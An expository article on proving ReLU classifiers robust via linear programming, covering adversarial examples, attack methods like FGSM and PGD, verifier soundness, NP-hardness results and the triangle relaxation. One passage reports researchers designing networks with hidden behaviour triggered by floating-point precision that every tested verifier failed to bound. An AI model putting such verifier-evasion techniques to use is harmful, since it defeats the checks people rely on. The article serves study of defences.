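# Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Networks by Linear Programming

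## ReLU networks, small input changes and what a certificate says

Robustness certification means proving that a trained neural network gives an acceptable output for every input in a stated set. The network is usually an image classifier, and the set contains every image that can be made by changing each pixel of one photograph by at most a small amount. The proof must show that the predicted class is the same for all of these images. Running the network on examples cannot prove this, because there are too many images to try. Linear programming often can prove it for networks whose only nonlinear part is a simple function called the ReLU, though it sometimes fails on networks that are robust.

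### The network

A feedforward network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer first applies an affine map, multiplying its input vector by a matrix of weights and adding a vector of constants called biases. It then applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number separately. In a ReLU network, that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max{0, t}, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights and biases, which stay fixed throughout certification.

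Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks*, write a K-layer ReLU network with input $x$ and output $z$ as

$$x^{[0]} = x, \qquad \hat z^{[k]} = W^{[k-1]}x^{[k-1]} + b^{[k-1]}, \qquad x^{[k]} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\hat z^{[k]}), \qquad z = x^{[K]},$$

for k = 1 to K. The vector $\hat z^{[k]}$ holds the preactivations of layer k, the values before the ReLU, and $x^{[k]}$ holds the activations, the values after it. One coordinate of a layer is a neuron. A neuron is on when its preactivation is positive and off when its preactivation is negative, in which case its activation is zero. Many classifiers omit the ReLU on the last layer so that the final scores can be negative, and Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, define their networks that way. The choice makes no difference to the method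 beyond one nonlinear step more or less.

A network small enough to follow by hand has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1).$$

At the input (0.5, −1) the hidden preactivations are −0.5 and 1.5, so the first hidden neuron is off, the second is on, and their activations are 0 and 1.5. The output neuron's preactivation and output are both 0.5. For input changes too small to switch any neuron on or off, the output is $x_1 - x_2 - 1$, an affine function. In every ReLU network, each pattern of on and off neurons has its own affine formula, and certification is difficult because there are so many patterns.

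### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that they could make an image classifier err by adding a perturbation that people hardly notice. They found the perturbation by maximising the network's prediction error. The same perturbation could also cause errors in a second network trained on a different subset of the data, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

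Such inputs are called adversarial examples. The standard illustration is a photograph of a panda that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, altered by 0.007 per pixel value, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), the classifier's answer changed from "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence to "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) states that there are adversarial examples $\tilde x$ at a very small distance $\|x - \tilde x\|$ from a natural input $x$. The change is customarily small, but the definition does not require it to be. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) stresses that an input is adversarial because someone designed it to cause a mistake, whether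 or not a person can see the change.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain that such tiny changes matter because their effects add up across inputs. If a neuron has n inputs whose weights have average magnitude m, an attacker can raise the preactivation by εmn by shifting each input by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. This total grows with n even though the shift per input stays at ε. With 1,000 inputs, weights of magnitude 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the preactivation rises by 1. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and typically move it by about 0.03.

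Goodfellow and colleagues used the same reasoning to develop a quick way to build adversarial examples, the fast gradient sign method. It computes how the training loss changes with each input coordinate and moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that raises the loss. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, a maxout network (a relative of the ReLU network) misclassified 89.4 per cent of the images that this method produced. When they trained the network on images with random noise of the same size, it still misclassified 86.2 per cent of such adversarial images. High accuracy under random noise is therefore very weak evidence about the worst case.

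### Why a failed attack proves nothing

An attack is a search for an adversarial example. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many short gradient steps. If a step takes the input outside the permitted set, PGD moves it back to the nearest permitted point. Researchers generally run PGD from several random starting points.

A successful attack proves that the network is unsafe, because anyone can run the network on the input and check the output, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is safe. The small network above shows why. Suppose that both inputs range over [−1, 1] and, for now, that any output above 0.5 is unsafe. A gradient-based search starts at (0, 0), where both hidden activations are 0, the output neuron has preactivation −1, and the output is 0. Small changes to the input leave the output neuron off, so the gradient is zero and the search stops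 there without finding an unsafe input. Yet (1, 0) is unsafe, because both hidden activations and the output are 1 there.

With random restarts, the attack would succeed here, because the output is positive on five sixteenths of the square and the gradient leads from any of those points to an unsafe input. But in a network with thousands of inputs, the unsafe region may be so small that no run ever enters it.

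Defences trusted because known attacks failed against them have often been broken later. Wong and Kolter (2018), who brought the linear programming approach into training, describe this arms race in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own softened outputs, worked until a new attack defeated it. Attackers also broke many of the defences proposed at one machine learning conference before the review period ended.

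A certificate is a proof that covers every input in the set. It makes no assumption about how an attacker searches, so a stronger attack cannot overturn it. Li and colleagues describe attacks and certificates as approaching the same quantity from opposite sides. If PGD finds adversarial examples for 30 of 100 images and a verifier certifies 55, the network is robust on at least 55 and at most 70, and the status of the remaining 15 is unknown.

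A verifier is an algorithm that tries to produce such proofs. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares true every property that is true. A sound verifier therefore never certifies a network that is not robust. Li and colleagues define a complete verifier as one that declines to certify only when an adversarial example exists. For a sound verifier that always finishes, the two definitions of completeness are equivalent, and one that satisfies them can decide every robustness question given enough time.

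Soundness alone is trivial to achieve by refusing every request, and completeness alone by granting every request. Szász and colleagues point out that an attack is complete but unsound if one reads "found nothing" as "robust", because it finds nothing when no adversarial example exists but can also miss one that does.

The linear programming method is sound but incomplete. Some verifiers are both sound and complete, but the problem they solve is NP-complete, and their running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Linear programming certificates have no failure rate, unlike probabilistic certificates. Randomised smoothing, the best-known probabilistic method, takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability, say 99.9 per cent.

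### What a certificate covers

A certificate applies to one network, one input set and one output property. Retraining the network, widening the set or changing the property requires a new proof.

The input set X is usually a box around a nominal input $\bar x$, containing every input whose coordinates each differ from those of $\bar x$ by at most ε ($\|x - \bar x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$). The output property might be that the score for "panda" stays at least as high as the score for "gibbon". To show that the predicted class never changes, one proves this against each rival class. Each proof applies to only one photograph, so a single figure for a whole classifier is a count of separate proofs. For instance, Wong and Kolter trained a digit classifier with a provable test error below 5.8 per cent against any change of at most 0.1 per pixel. This means that for more than 94.2 per cent of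 the test images, a certificate proves that the network gives the right answer across the whole box.

Anderson and colleagues observe that a proof covering the worst input in X also covers random inputs from X, whatever their distribution.

If nobody has checked the label, however, a certificate can establish only that the network's answer stays the same throughout the box. A network that mistakes a panda for a gibbon may do so on every image in the box, and a sound verifier will then correctly certify that the answer "gibbon" does not change. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Position*. A classifier that gives the same answer to every input can be certified everywhere. An adversarial example can also be certified, so a certificate for an incoming image does not reveal whether someone has tampered with it. They conclude that certified guarantees today "may provide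 more security theater than actual security". The objection is sound for a deployed system, where the true class is unknown. It is much weaker for a test with known labels, because the verifier can check directly whether the correct class scores highest throughout the box.

The choice of X is a separate weakness that a better verifier cannot fix. Shifting a black-and-white drawing sideways by one pixel leaves it looking the same to a person, but pixels along its edges switch between black and white, which puts the new image far outside any small box around the original. Cullen and colleagues note that rotations and translations generally fall outside the usual input sets. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) criticises much of the literature for claiming to improve security while studying perturbations under unrealistic restrictions. An attacker who controls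 the image has no reason to stay within ε. A box certificate is therefore good evidence that a network withstands small sensor errors and pixel-level tampering, but much weaker evidence that it withstands an attacker who can change the image freely.

A certificate's proof is about a function of real numbers, but computers evaluate that function with rounding, so the proof does not automatically carry over to the running program. Szász and colleagues give the example of $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$, which comes out as 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Acting as an adversary, they exploited such discrepancies to design networks with hidden behaviour that switches on only under a particular precision or order of operations. Every verifier they tested failed to bound what these networks did when deployed.

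### Polytopes, linear programs and relaxations

The method uses convex sets and polytopes. A set is convex if the straight line segment between any two of its points stays inside it, so a disc is convex but a crescent is not. A polytope here is a convex body with finitely many flat faces, in any number of dimensions. Each face comes from one linear inequality, and the box around a nominal input is a polytope with two inequalities per coordinate.

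Solving a linear program means finding the highest point of a convex shape with flat faces, like a cut gemstone, where a linear function of the coordinates measures height. Some corner always attains the maximum, and moving uphill along the edges leads to it because a convex shape has no lower peaks to get stuck on. This is why computers can solve linear programs reliably even with very many variables.

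Anderson and colleagues note that the set of possible outputs of a ReLU network is generally nonconvex, even when the input set is convex. For example, suppose a network has a single input t between −1 and 1 and the two outputs ReLU(t) and ReLU(−t). At most one output is positive at a time, so the possible output pairs form an L made up of the segments from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and from (0, 0) to (0, 1). This set is nonconvex because no input produces (0.5, 0.5), the point halfway between the two tips.

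The remedy is a relaxation, which replaces the awkwardly shaped set with a larger, simpler set that contains it. The maximum over the larger set is at least as high as the original maximum, because every original point is still available.

The maximum of the relaxed problem is therefore an upper bound on the true maximum, and if this bound is within the safe limit, the network is safe. Suppose that in the L-shaped example the sum of the two outputs must not exceed 1.5. The true maximum of the sum is 1. If we relax the L to the solid triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the maximum is still 1, which proves safety. If we relax it to the square with opposite corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), the maximum becomes 2, at a point that the network never reaches. The square is a valid relaxation, but its bound is above the limit, and the bound alone doesn't show whether the network is unsafe or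 the relaxation is too loose. Tighter relaxations certify more networks but usually take longer to compute, and Li and colleagues regard this trade-off as the main obstacle to verification.

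## Certification as maximising a linear function of the output

A network is safe on an input set when its worst output there is still acceptable. If a linear function of the output measures how bad an output is, finding the worst one is an optimisation problem:

$$f^* = \max\; c^\top x^{[K]} \quad \text{subject to} \quad x^{[0]} \in X, \qquad x^{[k+1]} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{[k]}x^{[k]}\big) \;\text{ for } k = 0,\dots,K-1.$$

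The input set X is a polytope, and the vector c holds the weights of the linear function. The variables are the activations of all the layers, but only the input $x^{[0]}$ is free, because the equations determine each later layer from the one before. Some input attains the maximum, since X is closed and bounded and the network is continuous. The linear programming method gives an upper bound on this exact maximum, f*.

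The objective, the inequalities that describe X and the products $W^{[k]}x^{[k]}$ are linear. Only the ReLU equations are nonlinear, and they make the feasible set nonconvex. For example, a neuron's preactivation and activation can be (−1, 0) or (1, 1), but not the midpoint (0, 0.5).

The equations above contain no bias vectors, although most trained networks have them. Anderson and colleagues absorb each bias into the weight matrix by appending a coordinate fixed at 1 to the activations:

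$$Wx + b = \begin{bmatrix} W & b \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} x \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The next layer needs a 1 as well, so every matrix except the last also gains a bottom row of zeros ending in a 1. That row copies the constant forward, and the ReLU leaves it alone because ReLU(1) = 1. For the small network of the previous section, with hidden neurons $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and output $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-1)$, this gives

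$$x^{[0]} = \begin{bmatrix} x_1 \\ x_2 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W^{[0]} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W^{[1]} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The first layer produces $(h_1, h_2, 1)$, and the second computes $h_1 + h_2 - 1$ before the final ReLU. The network computes the same function as before, and the only change to X is the added condition that the third coordinate equals 1.

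### Safe sets

Anderson and colleagues describe the acceptable outputs by a safe set $S = \{z : Cz \le d\}$, which may be unbounded. Each row of the matrix C and the matching entry of d give one linear inequality, $c_i^\top z \le d_i$. For example, requiring the output to be at most 1.5 takes one row, with C = 1 and d = 1.5, while requiring it to lie between 0.2 and 1.5 takes two rows, $z \le 1.5$ and $-z \le -0.2$.

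The network is safe if every input in X satisfies every row, and one can check this a row at a time:

$$\max_{x \in X}\; c_i^\top z \;\le\; d_i \qquad \text{for every row } i.$$

Each row therefore needs its own maximisation. The worst input for one row may be harmless for another, which is fine because each row has to hold on the whole of X. Adding the rows and maximising once would not work, since slack in the other inequalities could offset a large violation of one.

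This description covers only requirements that join inequalities by "and". Suppose an output is acceptable if at least one of two scores stays above 0.5. The acceptable outputs then form a nonconvex region, which no matrix C can describe. Proving that both scores stay above 0.5 would be sufficient, but that is a stronger claim and may be false for a network that meets the original requirement.

The limit $d_i$ can also go into the objective. The 2021 formulation does this by appending a constant 1 to the output vector and giving it weight $-d_i$. The earlier conference version, *Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2020), solves the problem with d = 0 and shifts the result. Both give the maximum of $c_i^\top z - d_i$, so the test becomes f* ≤ 0.

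### Classification and margins

A classifier picks the class with the highest score. Let $e_i$ be the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. To check that rival class i never overtakes the true class, take

$$c = e_i - e_{\text{true}}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad c^\top z = z_i - z_{\text{true}}.$$

If the first of three classes is the true one and the third is the rival, c is (−1, 0, 1). Scores of (2.0, 0.5, 1.4) then give −0.6, so the rival's score is 0.6 lower than the true class's. If the maximum of this difference over X is at most 0, no input in X gives the rival a higher score than the true class. Setting i = true gives the zero vector, which needs no maximisation, so a digit classifier with ten classes requires nine maximisations per image and one with a thousand classes requires 999.

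The test f* ≤ 0 allows a tie, which matters if the software breaks ties in the rival's favour. Requiring f* < 0 rules ties out.

Many papers state the same problem as a minimisation. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, minimise the margin, the true class's score minus the rival's, and call the network robust if the smallest margin is positive. Since the margin is the negative of $c^\top z$,

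$$\min_{x \in X}\,(z_{\text{true}} - z_i) \;=\; -\max_{x \in X}\,(z_i - z_{\text{true}}) \;=\; -f^*.$$

An upper bound of −0.2 on f* is therefore the same as a lower bound of 0.2 on the margin. Salman and colleagues also minimise over the rivals in the same step, which gives the smallest of the separate margins.

### The ReLU on the last layer

The formulation above keeps the ReLU on the output layer, which many classifiers omit. Authors are not always consistent about this. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) put a ReLU on every layer after the input in their general definition. But their small running example always outputs its input, and a network ending in a ReLU cannot do that when the input is negative.

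For classification, a final ReLU can invalidate a certificate. Suppose that at some input in X the true class has a raw score of −1 and a rival class has −0.5, so the network misclassifies the input. After the ReLU both scores are 0, and so is their difference. If the difference is at most 0 at every other input in X, then f* ≤ 0 and the maximisation certifies the network despite the mistake.

This can happen only when neither raw score is positive. If the rival leads with a positive score, it still leads after clipping, because the ReLU leaves its score unchanged and raises a negative true score only to 0. The strict test f* < 0 is safe even with clipping, since the true class can exceed the rival after the ReLU only if its raw score was positive and higher. But the test rejects robust classifiers in which the true class leads with a negative score at some input.

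One repair is to add the same constant M to every preactivation of the last layer, with M large enough that none of them is negative anywhere in X. The final ReLU then changes nothing, and M cancels from every difference of scores. With M = 1, the two scores above become 0 and 0.5, and the mistake is visible as a difference of 0.5. Choosing M requires a lower bound on the last preactivations over X, but any valid bound works, even a loose one.

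A neater repair drops the last ReLU altogether. If the scores are $y = Vx^{[K]} + v$, where $x^{[K]}$ is now the last hidden layer, then

$$y_i - y_{\text{true}} = (V_i - V_{\text{true}})\,x^{[K]} + v_i - v_{\text{true}},$$

with $V_i$ denoting row i of V. This is a linear function of $x^{[K]}$ plus a constant, so the problem has the required form with $c^\top = V_i - V_{\text{true}}$. Salman and colleagues set up their verification problem this way, with the opposite sign because they minimise. The same substitution works for any safe set, since $Cy \le d$ is equivalent to $CVx^{[K]} \le d - Cv$. It needs no bound M and leaves one nonlinear layer fewer, so it is usually the better choice.

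### The example network, solved exactly

The small network already includes the final ReLU, so no repair is necessary. Let both inputs range over [−1, 1] and let c = 1. We call the network safe if its output is at most 1.5.

The output $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1)$ grows with $h_1 + h_2$, so it is enough to find the largest value of that sum. Which formula applies depends on the signs of $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, and those signs change along the two diagonals of the square. The diagonals cut the square into four triangles, one for each combination of on and off:

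| $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Part of the square | $h_1 + h_2$ | Largest sum | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | right triangle, $x_1 \ge \lvert x_2 \rvert$ | $2x_1$ | 2 | the whole edge $x_1 = 1$ |
| on | off | top triangle, $x_2 \ge \lvert x_1 \rvert$ | $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 | (1, 1) |
| off | on | bottom triangle, $x_2 \le -\lvert x_1 \rvert$ | $x_1 - x_2$ | 2 | (1, −1) |
| off | off | left triangle, $x_1 \le -\lvert x_2 \rvert$ | 0 | 0 | everywhere |

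The sum never exceeds 2. It reaches 2 along the entire edge $x_1 = 1$, because at the point (1, t) the two hidden activations are 1 + t and 1 − t. The largest output is therefore f* = 2 − 1 = 1, so the network is safe by a margin of 0.5.

An exact solution proves the network either safe or unsafe. Under the stricter limit of 0.5 from the previous section, for example, f* = 1 would prove it unsafe.

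### One linear program per activation pattern

In principle, the same procedure works for any ReLU network. An activation pattern specifies whether each neuron is on or off. The diagonal matrix $D^{[k]}$ represents the pattern of layer k, with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Under that pattern the layer computes $x^{[k]} = D^{[k]}W^{[k-1]}x^{[k-1]}$, so every activation is a fixed linear function of the input. An input x produces the pattern if each on-neuron's preactivation is at least 0 and each off-neuron's is at most 0, and these conditions are also linear inequalities in x. Maximising $c^\top x^{[K]}$ under one pattern is therefore a linear program, and f* is the largest of these maxima over all patterns that some input in X can produce.

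In the example, when $h_1$ and the output neuron are on and $h_2$ is off, the linear program is to maximise $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ over the square, subject to $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$, $x_1 - x_2 \le 0$ and $x_1 + x_2 - 1 \ge 0$. The maximum is 1, at the corner (1, 1). Seven of the eight possible on/off patterns for the three neurons occur in the square. The eighth cannot occur because the output neuron is always off when both hidden neurons are off.

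The difficulty is the large number of possible patterns. A stable neuron, whose preactivation keeps one sign throughout X, has one possible state. An unstable neuron has two, so N unstable neurons allow up to $2^N$ patterns. Katz and colleagues studied 45 networks from a prototype collision avoidance system for aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. If all 300 were unstable, a network could have up to $2^{300}$ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

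Most of these patterns are usually impossible. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that lists only those that occur on a region of full dimension. It starts with the whole input space, which each neuron of the first hidden layer divides with the hyperplane where its preactivation is zero. On each resulting piece, the preactivations of the second layer are affine functions of the input, so they cut the piece with further hyperplanes. The same process continues through the remaining layers. The algorithm uses linear programming to discard empty and flat pieces, and then one solves a linear program on each remaining piece.

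The reduction depends on the number of inputs d. In d dimensions, n hyperplanes make at most $\binom{n}{0} + \binom{n}{1} + \dots + \binom{n}{d}$ pieces, which grows like $n^d$ instead of $2^n$. Fifty neurons with two inputs produce at most 1,276 pieces in one layer. With five inputs, as in the aircraft networks, fifty neurons can produce about 2.4 million pieces, and six such layers in a row can produce up to about 2 × 10³⁸, which is far fewer than 2 × 10⁹⁰ but still too many to check one by one.

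### NP-completeness

NP-completeness is a well-known barrier to a better algorithm for the exact problem. A yes-or-no question is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. It is NP-complete if a fast algorithm for it would also give a fast algorithm for every question in NP. "Fast" means the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for any NP-complete question, and most computer scientists believe none exists. For certification, the question is whether X contains an unsafe input.

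A short argument shows why this is hard. Given a graph, MaxCut asks for a division of the nodes into two groups such that as many edges as possible run between the groups, and computing this number is NP-hard. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a network that computes it. Each node i becomes an input $x_i$ between 0 and 1, and each edge becomes two hidden neurons whose sum is the distance between its endpoints:

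$$g(x) = \sum_{\text{edges } ij} \big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - x_j) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_j - x_i)\big) = \sum_{\text{edges } ij} |x_i - x_j|.$$

If every input is 0 or 1, g counts the edges between the zeros and the ones. With the other inputs fixed, g is a convex function of $x_i$, so moving $x_i$ to one of its two endpoints gives a value at least as high. Doing this for each input in turn makes every input 0 or 1 without lowering g, so the maximum of g over the box is the size of the largest cut. For a triangle the maximum is 2, since at least one of the three edges has both ends in the same group. A fast algorithm for computing f* for networks with one hidden layer would therefore give a fast algorithm for MaxCut.

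The original proof, by Katz and colleagues, used a different argument. They claimed NP-completeness for ReLU networks with linear conditions on the inputs and outputs, and later papers, including those by Salman and colleagues and by Anderson and colleagues, cite them for it. Sälzer and Lange re-examined the result in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). In their expanded version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), they find no reason to doubt the claim but show that both halves of the proof were flawed.

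The first half has to show that an unsafe network has a short proof that it is unsafe. Katz and colleagues proposed the unsafe input itself, which one can check by running the network. But the input is a list of real numbers, and they did not show that a reasonable number of digits is enough to write it down. Sälzer and Lange instead use the activation pattern, which takes one bit per ReLU and which one can check by solving one linear program. Since a solvable linear program with rational coefficients always has an optimal solution of moderate length, this also bounds the number of digits needed to write down an unsafe input. Their argument assumes rational weights and biases.

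The second half encodes a logical formula in a network. The problem 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of clauses, each an "or" of three variables or negated variables. Each variable becomes an input in [0, 1], and a small subnetwork has to reject inputs that are not close to 0 or 1. The original subnetwork was

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\varepsilon - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x + \varepsilon - 1),$$

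which supposedly lies between 0 and ε only if x is within ε of 0 or 1. With ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5, both terms are 0 and the halfway value passes. In fact every x in [0, 1] passes. The replacement that Sälzer and Lange propose is $\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12) - \tfrac12$, which equals $|x - \tfrac12| - \tfrac12$ and is zero only at 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues had fixed this half themselves in an extended version of their paper, though not the other.

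Sälzer and Lange prove that the question stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer, a single output and a box of inputs. Their network sums $|x_i - \tfrac12|$ over the n inputs and subtracts a penalty for each clause of a Boolean formula. The sum is at most n/2 and equals n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1, and the penalties are all zero only if every clause holds. So the maximum output is n/2 if the formula is satisfiable and lower otherwise. The problem also remains hard if every weight and bias is one of three values, one negative, one positive and zero.

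Another of their theorems covers networks in which every ReLU has at most one input with a nonzero weight, but it does not imply that certification is hard for these networks. The theorem relies on several conditions that the outputs must meet at the same time, whereas the certification problem tests one inequality at a time. For the network in their proof, any single linear function of the outputs is a sum of functions of one input each, and maximising such a sum over a box is easy.

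Deciding whether a network is safe is the complement of deciding whether it has an unsafe input, so it belongs to coNP. An unsafe input is easy to check, but no comparable proof of safety is known in general. If every safe network had a short, quickly checkable proof of safety, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers doubt. Linear programming certificates are short and easy to check, so some safe networks probably don't have one.

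### Approximation is hard too

Perhaps an approximate value of f* is easier to find. Soltanalian gives a second construction that limits this hope. It turns a 3-SAT formula with m clauses into a network with one hidden layer and four ReLUs per clause, and its maximum over the unit box is

$$f^* = \frac{m - u^*}{3},$$

where u* is the smallest number of clauses that any choice of true and false leaves unsatisfied. A satisfiable formula gives f* = m/3. By a classical theorem of Håstad, it is NP-hard to tell satisfiable formulas from those in which every choice fails at least a tenth of the clauses, and for the latter f* is at most nine tenths of m/3.

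Suppose a polynomial-time method always returned an upper bound smaller than 10/9 of f*. Its bound would be below m/3 for every formula of the second kind and at least m/3 for every satisfiable one. The method would therefore distinguish the two kinds in polynomial time, which is impossible unless P = NP. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, so if P ≠ NP, the linear programming relaxation gives an upper bound that exceeds f* by at least a ninth on some networks with a single hidden layer.

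Froese and colleagues prove a stronger result for inputs that range over all of $\mathbb{R}^d$ rather than a box, namely that approximating the maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. Such an approximation would distinguish a maximum of zero from a positive one, and deciding whether a network ever has a positive output is NP-hard.

### Restrictions that do and do not help

These theorems are about whole families of networks, so a narrower family might be tractable. The simplest restriction that works is a fixed bound on the number of ReLUs. Sälzer and Lange point out that the question then takes polynomial time, because the number of activation patterns is bounded too. Neurons known to be stable add no patterns, so the question can be easy even for a large network if the input box is tiny.

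The problem is also easier when the number of inputs is small and the depth is fixed. The algorithm of Froese and colleagues finds the maximum over a polyhedron in time $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ times a polynomial in the size of the problem, where d is the number of inputs, n is the number of neurons per hidden layer and ℓ − 1 is the number of hidden layers. With one hidden layer and two inputs, the first factor is roughly $n^2$. Two inputs are enough, for instance, when X contains every version of one photograph that a change of brightness and contrast can produce. If hundreds of pixels vary independently, the exponent is at least in the hundreds and the bound is too large to be practical.

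Froese and colleagues show that almost certainly no algorithm can keep d out of the exponent, even for networks with one hidden layer. They start from the problem of deciding whether a graph whose nodes have k colours contains k nodes, one of each colour, that are all connected to each other. The network they build has only k inputs, one per colour. Each node gets its own number, and the output gains 1 for each input that equals the number of a node of its colour. It gains another 1 for each pair of inputs whose sum equals the sum of the numbers of two nodes joined by an edge. The numbers come from a set in which all pairwise sums differ, so each sum identifies its edge. With three colours, the maximum output is 6 if the graph has a triangle with one node of each colour, and at most 5 if it does not.

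Finding these groups of nodes takes time that grows roughly as the size of the graph to the power k, unless the exponential time hypothesis is false. This standard conjecture states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time $2^{o(n)}$, where the exponent grows more slowly than n. The lower bound carries over to verification with d inputs, so enumerating the pieces is essentially the best possible method. The theorems let inputs range over all of $\mathbb{R}^d$, but the network just described reaches its maximum inside a box that one can compute in advance, so restricting the inputs to a bounded set does not remove the difficulty.

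Froese and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even with a single input if the number of layers may grow. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, a preprint from October 2026, prove that it is NP-complete even for networks with one input in [0, 1] and four neurons per hidden layer, if the depth is unrestricted. With one neuron per layer, the problem takes polynomial time because the network computes a monotone function, whose maximum is at one end of the interval. The complexity for widths 2 and 3 remains open.

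The difficulty in their proof is to pack n true-or-false values into one real number and read them out again. Binary digits don't work because the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at one half, and a ReLU network computes a continuous function. Bournez and colleagues instead write the number in base 4, using only the digits 1 for true and 3 for false. "True, false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 0.4375. Codes that begin with 1 are then at least 1/4 away from codes that begin with 3, so a continuous function can change value between them. Another subnetwork, two neurons wide, outputs zero on small neighbourhoods of the $2^n$ valid codes and a positive error elsewhere. The network carries that error to the end so that inputs that encode nothing cannot be counted as solutions.

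Verification remains hard even when a little noise keeps the weights from lining up exactly, assuming the standard conjecture that NP is not contained in BPP. Soltanalian proves this for independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $2^{-11}$, or about 0.0005, added to every weight and bias. The base networks have one hidden layer, weights between −1 and 1, and inputs in a unit box. In the 3-SAT construction, f* differs from the safe limit by at least m/60, where m is the number of clauses. The noise is too small to close this gap, and the noisy network has the same answer as the original with probability at least $1 - e^{-m/8}$. A sound and complete verifier that was fast on average over the noise, for every base network, would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for 3-SAT, which the conjecture rules out.

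This result still concerns base networks picked by an adversary, and Soltanalian states that it does not show that typical trained networks are hard. The evidence on trained networks is mixed. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of the aircraft networks with Reluplex, an exact solver that decides whether a neuron is on or off only when it has to. One property was that the network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. They found that the search could ignore many of the ReLUs, which shrank it by an order of magnitude or more. But Salman and colleagues note that Reluplex can take several hours to find the smallest harmful change to a single input of a network with 300 neurons. They also report that an exact verifier based on integer programming is fast on networks trained with Wong and Kolter's linear programming method and much slower on normally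 trained ones.

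## The linear programming relaxation

The linear programming relaxation replaces each ReLU equation in the exact problem with linear inequalities that the true activation always satisfies, and keeps everything else. The result is a linear program whose maximum, the LP value f̂*, is never below f*.

### The triangle for one neuron

For a neuron with preactivation ẑ and activation x = ReLU(ẑ), the relaxation requires two numbers, l and u, such that l ≤ ẑ ≤ u for every input in X. Such preactivation bounds exist for every neuron because X is bounded. Several methods can compute them, and some give much tighter bounds than others. Suppose for now that l < 0 < u, so the neuron is unstable.

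Between l and u, the graph of the ReLU consists of two line segments, one from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and the other from (0, 0) to (u, u). The graph is not convex. Its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it, is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The triangle contains the graph because the two segments are two of its sides, and any convex set that contains the graph must contain the three corners and therefore the whole triangle.

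Each side of the triangle gives one linear inequality:

$$x \ge 0, \qquad x \ge \hat z, \qquad x \le \frac{u(\hat z - l)}{u - l}.$$

The first two inequalities come from the ReLU graph. The third comes from the chord between the graph's endpoints, which is 0 at ẑ = l and u at ẑ = u. For example, with l = −1 and u = 3, the chord inequality is x ≤ 3(ẑ + 1)/4. At ẑ = 0 the true activation is 0, but the triangle allows any value from 0 to 0.75.

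These three inequalities appear in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017). Researchers call them the triangle relaxation, the Δ relaxation or, after Ehlers's solver, the Planet relaxation. Wong and Kolter write the chord inequality without a fraction, as $-u\hat z + (u-l)x \le -ul$.

Salman and colleagues derive the triangle using a method that also works for other activation functions. It bounds the activation from below by the greatest convex function that never exceeds it, and from above by the smallest concave function that is never below it. The ReLU is convex, so it is its own lower bound, which can be written as two linear inequalities. The upper bound is the chord. For a smooth function such as the hyperbolic tangent, the resulting region has a partly curved boundary, so the relaxed problem is still convex but no longer a linear program.

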